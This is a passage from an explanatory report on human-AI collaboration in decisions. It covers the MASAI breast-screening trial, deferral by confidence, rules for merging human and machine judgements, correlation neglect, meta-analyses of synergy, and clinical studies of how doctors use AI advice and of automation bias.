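*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software was set so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score, but only 7.2% scored 10 in the trial. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the scan before turning on the software's marks. They were also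 told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. When the software failed to produce a score, the examination went through standard reading.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
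| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 12% lower with AI, but this difference was not significant. According to Gommers and colleagues, the data are compatible with a change ranging from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial still met its main goal of ruling out a rise of more than 20%.

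The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet the totals are 420 and 355. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that would otherwise not have surfaced within two years, and finding those early could save lives or lead to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, with no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers. That is encouraging, but a clear fall in interval cancers would have been better evidence of benefit.

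In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. They acknowledge that they did not measure the time saved. Assuming 50 readings an hour, they estimate that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 months less to do the readings for the AI-supported group. The saving would be smaller if radiologists take longer over a scan when nobody else will read it.

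Their analysis also shows where the cancers were.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The trial didn't test whether software could clear the first group alone. That would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six cancers that radiologists found. The six are only the cancers that a radiologist caught while knowing that the score was low, and the table leaves out those that the radiologist missed too. Radiologists also recalled some women because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump, while the software had only the images. At the other end of the scale, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women in the top 1%. Recalling all of them automatically would have added 301 recalls to the 861 in the AI-supported group.

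ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to testing AI reading alone, but according to Hernström and colleagues, two radiologists still decided on the scans that the software flagged. MASAI cannot show how much of its result came from dividing the cases, because the radiologists also received the software's scores and marks as advice.

### Where the division breaks down

Deferral catches an error only when the machine's confidence is low. Suppose 50 of the 700 routine cases in the worked example come from a new scanner, and the machine is right on half of them but still reports 98% confidence. It now gets 662 of the 700 right. Adding the person's 255 gives 917, fewer than the 920 the person would get right alone. A random check of 5% of the machine's cases would find about two errors instead of the usual one or none, a difference that is easy to overlook. It is safer to send every case from a new scanner,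 clinic or type of customer to a person until the machine has been right on enough of them.

An AI's confidence can also be unreliable on familiar material. Gor, Sung and Hou (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied teams of people and AI in a question-answering game. They found that the AI's reported confidence was about as reliable as chance when the people and the AI disagreed, which is when it matters most who decides.

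People may do worse on the cases they receive than their overall record suggests. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social science questions. It found that the errors of people and models were positively correlated, so questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. In the fact-checking experiment, people working without the estimate were right on 69% of all statements but only 64% of those the AI was uncertain about. A day of only difficult cases is also more tiring than a mixed one, and people who never see routine cases may lose skill. An organisation should therefore measure how well staff do on the kind and number of cases they will get.

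A confidence threshold can be dangerous when positives are rare. Leaving aside the top 1%, about 3% of the women with a score of 10 in Lång and colleagues' analysis had a cancer found at screening. Software could give a typical woman in this group a 97% chance of being healthy, so a rule that accepted any answer above 95% confidence would send most of the group home. Radiologists found 72 cancers in this group. The rule has to compare the consequences of the two errors, as above, or rank women by risk, as MASAI did.

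Cancers are so rare among low-risk examinations that these are also hard to read and audit. At 50 readings an hour, a radiologist working through examinations with scores of 1 to 7 would find one cancer in about 100 hours. Lång and colleagues hoped that seeing a low score would make radiologists raise fewer false alarms, but expecting a normal scan could also lead them to overlook a cancer. If software cleared these scans alone, a hospital that rechecked 3,000 of them and found no cancer could rule out only a rate of missed cancers above roughly 1 in 1,000 scans, which is five times the rate at which radiologists found cancers in this group.

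Finally, a division that works on average can serve some groups badly. Suppose a bank's model has seen few recent immigrants, so it passes 60% of their applications to an officer, but only 20% of everyone else's. If the model answers in a minute and an officer takes two weeks, immigrants will face the longer wait three times as often. If the model is instead wrongly confident about immigrants, it will make more errors on their applications that nobody reviews. In MASAI, up to 35% of the women eligible for screening were of immigrant background, but the researchers had no data on ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether the procedure worked equally well for different ethnic groups.

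The person can also be the weaker judge for one group. Suppose that 60 of the 300 difficult cases in the worked example come from a minority group. The person is right on 65% of these and on 90% of the other 240, which still averages 85%, while the machine is right on 70% of both. Deferring all 300 to the person gives the same total of 941 right decisions, but the minority gets 39 right decisions instead of the 42 the machine would have given it. Leaving those 60 cases with the machine would raise the total to 944. To find this out, the organisation needs enough recorded answers from the person on that group's cases.

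## Combining two judgements without counting evidence twice

An organisation can collect a judgement on each case from both a person and a machine and combine the two by a fixed rule, instead of giving the case to only one of them. The right rule depends on how much evidence the person and the machine share, because a second judgement based on the same facts as the first adds little.

### Averages, confidence and odds

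Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a doctor and a model each estimate one patient's risk at 20%. Averaging the two estimates gives 20%, which is right if both relied on the same blood test. But if the doctor relied on a physical examination and only the model used the blood test, two separate findings point to the disease, and the risk is higher than 20%.

Multiplying odds combines two judgements while counting the starting risk only once. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose a patient's starting risk of a disease is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and either of two findings alone would raise it to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each finding then multiplies the odds by 4.75. Suppose also that the findings are independent, meaning that once we know whether a patient has the disease, one finding gives no clue to the other. The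 combined odds are then 1/19 × 4.75 × 4.75, or about 1.19, which is a risk of 54%.

Most real cases probably fall somewhere between 20% and 54%. A more flexible rule gives each party's factor a weight:

merged odds = prior odds × (person's factor)<sup>*w*</sup> × (machine's factor)<sup>*v*</sup>

With both weights at 1, the rule multiplies the odds in full and gives 54%. With both at ½, it gives 20% again, and with both at ¾, it gives 35%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can estimate the weights from past cases. It estimates both weights together, so they tend to be lower when the two parties use the same evidence.

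Weighting by confidence gives more influence to the more confident judgement. Multiplying odds does this automatically, because an extreme probability has a large effect on the result. Suppose 80% of a bank's applicants repay. A model gives one applicant a 95% chance of repaying, but a loan officer who has just heard that the applicant's employer closed puts it at 2%. The average is 48.5%, while multiplying the two odds and dividing by the odds for the 80% base rate, so that it isn't counted twice, gives about 9%. The result would be the same if the officer were equally sure but wrong, so confidence should count only as far as past cases justify it.

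### Two flags for a rare disease

Amin and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, use the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A person and a machine each catch 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. Among a million people, 1,000 have the disease. The person flags 700 of them and 9,990 of the healthy, so someone with one flag has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the errors are independent, the machine also flags 490 of those 700 and about 100 of those 9,990, so someone with both flags has an 83.1% chance of being ill. Doctors who treat only patients with a risk above 50% would therefore need both flags before treating someone.

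Suppose instead that the same harmless shadows on a scan mislead both the person and the machine. Of the patients the person flagged, the machine now also flags 30% of the healthy ones instead of 1%, and 85% of the ill ones instead of 70%. Each can still be as accurate on its own as before. But the patients flagged by both now include 595 who are ill and 2,997 who are healthy, so the chance that such a patient is ill is about 17%. A clinic that multiplied the odds would still calculate 83%, and it would treat five healthy people for every ill one.

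### The cost of overlap

Correlation neglect means treating two judgements as independent when they share evidence. Amin and colleagues calculate how much harm it does when a person and a machine each estimate a number, such as how many weeks a patient will take to recover. In their model, each averages a set of equally informative clues. Information overlap, written *λ*, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has.

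The model describes how good an estimate is by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error and rises in proportion to the number of clues. Let *τ*<sub>0</sub> be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *τ*<sub>H</sub> that of the person's evidence and *τ*<sub>A</sub> that of the machine's. The expected squared errors are:

- person alone: 1/(*τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>H</sub>)
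- machine alone: 1/(*τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>A</sub>)
- both, merged as if independent: 1/*T* + 2*λτ*<sub>A</sub>/*T*², where *T* = *τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>H</sub> + *τ*<sub>A</sub>

The term 2*λτ*<sub>A</sub>/*T*² is the penalty for overlap. For example, the prior might have a precision of 1, the person 4 and the machine 1, which could mean the person has 40 clues and the machine has 10. The person alone has an expected error of 1/5, or 0.200. If the person knows none of the machine's clues, merging lowers the error to 1/6, or 0.167. If the person knows nine of the ten, *λ* is 0.9, the penalty is 0.05, and merging raises the error to 0.217.

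In this example, the machine's estimate would halve the expected error of someone who knew only the prior, from 1 to 0.5. But it makes this person's judgement less accurate, because they gain one new clue while double-counting nine they already had. For this pair, combining the two judgements as if they were independent stops helping once the overlap exceeds 0.6.

At an overlap of 0.9, a rule that correctly allowed for the overlap would lower the error only from 0.200 to 0.1995. The machine's average mixes its one new clue with nine the person already has. If the machine reported the new clue separately, the person would have 41 clues and an error of 0.196. When overlap is high, showing what the machine found may therefore be more useful than giving its overall estimate.

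The penalty is the same whether a person neglects the overlap or an organisation builds the mistake into its software.

### Three regimes as machines improve

The table applies the formulas to show which option has the lowest error at each level of machine precision, as the machine gains clues. The person's precision stays at 4, as in the example.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Merging is best | Machine alone is best |
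|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | Below 9.3 | Above 9.3 |
| 0.7 | Below 2 | From 2 to 4.8 | Above 4.8 |
| 0.95 | Below 4 | Never | Above 4 |

At an overlap of 0.7, the best choice changes twice as the machine improves. A weak machine adds too little to make up for the double counting, so the person should ignore it. A stronger one adds enough for synergy. Once the machine is good enough, its estimate is better used alone than merged with the person's. When overlap is below ½, even a weak machine helps, so the pair has synergy from the start. For this person, synergy becomes impossible once overlap reaches 0.9, and the best choice switches directly from the person to the machine when the machine becomes more precise.

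Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if machines keep improving and people don't get better at using them. But in the same model, combining the two judgements with a rule that accounts for overlapping evidence would never do worse than the machine alone.

These results come from a model with strong assumptions. It assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and that the person knows how precise each source is but ignores the overlap completely. In the model, overlap also stays roughly constant as the machine improves, because the machine draws its new clues at random from a fixed pool. A new sensor could change that by giving the machine facts that no person has. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to later research, so a hospital can't yet tell which row of the table applies to it.

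### Tests on images and diagnoses

The practical question is how much the errors of people and machines differ. For *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues distorted 1,200 photographs of things such as bears, boats and ovens to four degrees. They had 145 people sort the images into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same images. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two programs, or one of each.

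The judgements of a person and a program correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs. A person paired with a program could therefore do better than two people even when the program was the less accurate member, and better than two programs even when the person was. This happened only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues call this result complementarity. It differs from synergy, which compares a pair with its better member. Complementarity is the more useful comparison for a clinic that already plans to pay for a second opinion and has to decide whether to get it from a person or a program.

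Confidence ratings made the combined judgements considerably more accurate. On the most distorted images, pairs of one person and one program got 63.6% right when the rule for combining their judgements used only their answers. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the program's confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, plus a correction for typical mistakes in each category, accuracy reached 74.8%.

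Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, got good results by combining judgements with plain logistic regression, which runs in seconds. Neuroscientists and three language models had to tell real summaries of studies from versions with altered results. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though the models were slightly more accurate than the people. When the regression left out confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped. On the distorted photographs, however, leaving out confidence made no difference to mixed teams under this method, apparently because the programs were nearly always very confident. Yáñez and colleagues chose models and test questions on which people and machines performed similarly, since a far better machine would have left people little to add.

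Medical diagnoses are harder to combine because there are tens of thousands of possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, more than half of whom were still in training. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed up to five diagnoses for the same cases. Software matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the list's source. The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases, giving more weight to sources that were right when others were wrong, and tested the rule on the rest.

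Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. A model with a weight of 1.5 lists pneumonia first, heart failure second and the clot third. Pneumonia gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points, the clot gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and heart failure gets 0.75, so pneumonia leads the merged list.

The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians, yet adding a single physician still improved each model's results. Individual models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

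Those figures imply that a physician and the best model both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, more than the roughly 17% expected if their errors were independent. The merged lists did well partly because the question was open-ended. A physician and a model who were both wrong often named different diseases, so the points for wrong answers were split while the points for the correct diagnosis added up. Merging wouldn't have this advantage on a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers are always the same.

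Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice, because editors had chosen the cases partly for their teaching value. The models they tested are also old. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physicians with newer systems on 150 invented consultations. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, and the four general-purpose models scored between 67% and 79%. All four models and a specialised medical product were wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who answered was wrong too. Physicians may now have less to add to a group of models than they did in 2024, although eight cases are very few and most of the researchers work for the company that makes the medical product.

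Fairly independent errors can also become shared if one party sees the other's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. When the language model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list contained all of them in only 3%. An organisation that wants two independent judgements therefore has to keep the clinician's opinion out of the model's instructions and the model's answer from the clinician.

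### What no rule can guarantee

These experiments all had past cases with known answers. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) asked what a merging rule can guarantee without such cases. In their setting, two or more parties answer yes-or-no questions, and each gives a calibrated probability. The rule uses only these probabilities and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities. It counts as reliable if, in every possible set of cases, it gets at least as many right as the least accurate party.

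"A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration" proves that a rule for combining calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision can be guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate party only if it follows the same party every time, unless another party is completely certain. (If the favoured party says exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same answer.) Averaging, majority voting and trusting the most confident party therefore each do worse than every party in some set of cases. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. People and AI may still do better together than either would alone in a particular workplace, but calibration alone doesn't guarantee it.

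A small example shows how averaging can fail. A loan officer and a model estimate the chance that each of 32 applicants will repay.

| Applicants | Officer | Model | Average | Number who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 25% | 52.5% | 0 |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | 90% | 12 |
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 62.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 25% | 80% | 52.5% | 0 |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 12 |
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 62.5% | 1 |

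Both are perfectly calibrated. For example, the officer gives 15 applicants an 80% chance of repaying, and 12 of them do. If each predicts repayment whenever the probability is above 50%, each is correct for 28 of the 32 applicants. The average of their probabilities is above 50% for everyone, so the same rule predicts that all 32 will repay and is correct for only 26.

Data on joint errors solve the problem. A bank with records like these would see that nobody repays when one estimate is 80% and the other is 25%. A rule that refused those six applicants and accepted the rest would be right every time. From calibration alone, the bank would know how often applicants repay when the officer's estimate is 80%, but not how often they repay when hers is 80% and the model's is 25%. The theorem applies to rules chosen without that knowledge. Independence would also be enough to justify some rules,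 but nobody can simply assume that a person's judgements are independent of a machine's.

The exception for certainty suggests a modest way to work together, where one party decides and the other steps in only when it cannot be wrong. Peng and colleagues compare this to automated line calls in tennis. Confidence of 95% is not enough for the guarantee, because that figure may be far too high precisely when the other party disagrees.

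The theorem also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If the bank instead scores the probabilities themselves by squared error, averaging never does worse than the worst party. In the example it does better than both, with an error of 0.068 compared with 0.098 for each party alone. The same average could therefore help a bank that uses the probabilities to set interest rates but hurt one that only accepts or refuses.

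### Merging with a machine of unknown quality

An organisation that adopts a new model often has many of the model's predictions but few outcomes to check them against. Byun and Wilder examined this situation in July 2026. Their rule starts with the person's forecast and adds a small multiple of the part of the machine's forecast that the person's doesn't already predict. They ask whether this is sure to help when the person knows only that the machine's forecasts have at least some minimum link to the truth.

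It is if the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so that the machine doesn't tend to guess too high when the person does. If the errors are positively correlated, the rule is sure to help only when

*γ* < *δ* × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error)

where *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors and *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the machine's forecast and the truth. A more accurate person makes the right side smaller, so an expert needs stronger evidence about the machine before relying on it.

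Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and GPT-5's had a correlation of 0.963 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.216 on the results of 43 survey experiments. The larger figure may not be reliable. People's raw squared error on the forecasting questions was 0.514, about twice what someone would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question, so the forecasts or their scoring may have been unusual.

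On the survey experiments, the cautious rule reduced the error from 0.00524, for the person's calibrated forecast, to 0.00510. Byun and Wilder then told the model to reason against the usual view. The model's own error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the correlation between its errors and people's fell to −0.338, and the merged forecast became slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.00490. None of their other changes to the model's instructions made the correlation negative, so this isn't yet a dependable technique.

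### Why institutions seldom use fixed rules

Formulas have a good record, but *The hybrid confirmation tree* notes that few organisations merge independent human and AI judgements. It attributes this mainly to methods that need complicated weights and a lot of data.

Those data take a lot of work to collect. Amoei and colleagues give the example of a hospital that checks 1,000 cases and finds that only the clinician was wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in only 0.71%, so shared errors are about twice as common as chance would produce. Proving that errors are nearly independent is much harder. Suppose the hospital wants to be confident that shared errors are no more than 1.2 times as common as chance would produce. Even if the clinician's and the model's errors really were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would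 show this only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time. The hospital would also have to repeat the audit after each important change to the model.

Many organisations don't even have a record of their staff's unaided judgements to begin with.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* proposes a rule that combines judgements without weighting them. A person and a machine judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides between them. If each person is right 80% of the time, the machine is right 85% of the time, and all errors are independent, the rule gets 91% of cases right and needs the second person in 29% of them. If the second person always sided with the first, the rule would get only 80% right. Across six sets of real decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest, the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than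 a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% less human work. In *Beyond AI advice*, the rule also did better than a person advised by AI in every dataset, although some of that gain may come from the second person's extra judgement.

Cost and missing data therefore can't be the whole explanation. Professionals may resist a rule that turns their judgement into one input among several, especially when they know something decisive about a case and the rule gives it a fixed weight. A merged score can also be hard to defend to the person it affects. If a doctor and a model both estimated a patient's risk at 20% and the clinic acted on a combined figure of 54%, the clinic would have to explain a figure that neither of them gave.

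## Giving a person the machine's advice and the last word

Most organisations let the person who receives the machine's advice decide how to combine it with their own judgment. This requires no formula or audit of joint errors, and someone who knows a decisive fact can act on it at once. But people often have to judge the advice without knowing how reliable the machine is on similar cases.

### The experiments of 2020 to 2023

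Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured success in different ways, such as accuracy, error or quality, so the researchers converted the results to one scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

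Across 370 such comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). With the same standard deviation of 10 points, the average pair would be 6.4 points more accurate than the person alone and 2.3 points less accurate than its better member alone.

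The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the pair performed worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

The hotel-review and bird-image tasks described earlier show both patterns under one experimental design. The estimates below assume that people and the AI made errors independently, and that the pair was right whenever both members were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. In the hotel task, exactly one member was right in about 48 of every 100 reviews. The pair got about 29 of these right, compared with 33 if people had always copied the AI. In the bird task, exactly one member was right in about 36 of every 100 images. The pair got about 31 of these right, compared with 22 if people had always kept their own answer.

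Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That fits the bird result well, but part of the pattern would appear even if everyone judged this equally well, because a stronger machine leaves fewer cases in which a person is right to depart from its advice, as in the clinical datasets above.

The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost accuracy when they chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

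Nearly all of these experiments predate today's language models, although, as noted earlier, the average pattern also holds for generative AI. As models improve, the machine will be stronger than the person at more tasks, and the early experiments found losses on average for such tasks. But the results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average is a safe forecast for a particular workplace.

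### Experiments that let people learn

Most participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis to see what opportunities participants had to learn. Only 10 included outcome feedback in any condition. A typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. If the AI was wrong in a quarter of those cases, a participant would see seven or eight errors without being told which they were.

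The table gives the estimated synergy with and without feedback. Each credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| Conditions | Comparisons | *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

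Explanations were associated with gains only where people also got feedback. One plausible reason is that an explanation gives people something to check, such as which features the AI relied on, but they can learn which explanations to believe only by finding out when the AI was right. Where the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference.

All of this is uncertain. Only the loss for explanations without feedback has an interval that clearly excludes zero. The gain for explanations with feedback rests on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes a moderate loss. The evidence is also correlational, because no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers can give immediate feedback only on tasks with clear answers, and people and machines may work together better on those tasks even without feedback. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the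 original meta-analysis's other factors in turn, and the effects kept the same direction, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

*Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, a reanalysis from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, suggests that the earlier verdict was overly pessimistic. It may have been, because averages over a whole session hide any improvement towards the end, which would make feedback look less useful than it is. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. An experiment that assigns feedback at random would settle the matter much better than another reanalysis.

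### Radiologists who saw a machine's estimate

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the radiology experiment behind the earlier recommendation to give a case either to a radiologist or to AI but rarely to both. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and in some cases they also saw the AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest radiologists.

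The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its estimates moved participants' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing the average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%. That figure may slightly overstate the history's value because the specialists had also read it, but the result suggests that radiologists had useful information the AI lacked.

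Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a disease was absent, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also did better with it when they had been uncertain themselves, and worse when they had been confident that the patient was healthy.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a rule for how radiologists combined the two sources:

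log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's factor) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

This is essentially the weighted odds rule from the previous section, written in logarithms, so both weights should be 1 when the evidence is independent. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight (estimated *b* = 0.26) compared with their own (estimated *d* = 0.88). In the best-fitting model, they also ignored the overlap between the two, which is the correlation neglect described above.

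One person can make both of these errors, even though they seem to be opposites. Suppose a radiologist puts the risk of disease at 20%, and the AI's factor is 10. If that factor is based entirely on evidence the radiologist hasn't considered, the correct risk is 71%. If it is based only on the shadow that the radiologist already took into account, the correct risk is still 20%. The fitted rule gives 35% either way, which is much too low in the first case and too high in the second.

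This also explains why uncertain advice did harm. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although correctly combining the two sources would have lowered them. If radiologists had combined both perfectly, the pair would have been more accurate than 86% of radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78%. They missed this gain because of how they used the advice. A newer AI, or one that also read the clinical history, would change these figures.

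### Doctors who could consult a language model

A language model can discuss a case in writing, which might make its advice easier to judge than a bare probability. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested this with 50 American physicians in late 2023. All of them could use their usual sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which physicians had GPT-4 gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

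The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial found no clear benefit but could have missed a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, but this was based on only three runs through the six cases, using instructions the researchers had refined beforehand. The marking scheme may also have the same bias towards long answers mentioned earlier. Even so, the physicians clearly didn't use much of what the model could offer.

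Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better procedure would help. They used the same six cases and scoring scheme with 70 clinicians, and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. One group of clinicians saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered before the AI analysed the case. The AI also produced a synthesis that listed its agreements and disagreements with the clinician and critiqued each diagnosis. The clinician then gave a final answer.

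| Arrangement | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: chatbot available | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues: AI gives the first opinion | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues: AI gives the second opinion | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The first row gives medians and the other two give averages. The 75% comes from the initial answers of the clinicians who went first, since the trial had no separate group without AI. Their gain to 82% may partly reflect a second look at the case. The 85% avoids this problem because it comes from a different, randomly assigned group of clinicians.

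Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to the procedure. A better model probably doesn't explain it, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But the second trial took place a year later, and its clinicians had more experience with chatbots, which could also explain the improvement. A trial that randomly assigned clinicians to the plain chatbot or the structured version would help distinguish these explanations.

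Neither version of the structured procedure beat the AI alone, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed trials of this kind and also found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone, but they call the evidence highly uncertain. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that doctors who oversee AI-assisted care might make it worse. That is possible where the AI is consistently better than the doctors, but the two trials above and the earlier emergency-room experiment used only written cases.

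### Wrong advice that people follow

Human review protects patients only if people review effectively and consistently, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that they don't always do so. A trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into its suggestions for one group, while the other group's suggestions were error-free. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted GPT-4o, and that those exposed to flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores.

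The training evidently didn't protect them fully, but the trial doesn't show that the whole difference is automation bias. Suppose physicians would score 75% unaided, 85% with good advice and 73% with flawed advice. The two groups would then differ by 12 points, 10 because the second group missed out on useful help and only 2 because it followed errors. The trial can't separate these effects without a group that had no AI. Automation bias, in the sense used here, also requires that the physician's own judgement or other evidence contradicted the advice. A physician who has no idea what is wrong with a patient and accepts a plausible suggestion has made a different kind of error.

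A mixture of good and bad advice makes a better test, because people do badly if they accept all of it or reject all of it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 72 physicians with training in AI. Three of the six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained deliberate errors.

Advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked each participant six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and let them decline to answer any of them. They chose details that were unlikely to appear in online text, so the AI was nearly always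 wrong. In some conditions, participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| Stored AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| Same, with confidence ratings and money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| On request, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
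| Same, with money at stake and reminders | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer appears automatically | 35% | 1% |
| Same, with money at stake and reminders | 39% | 7% |

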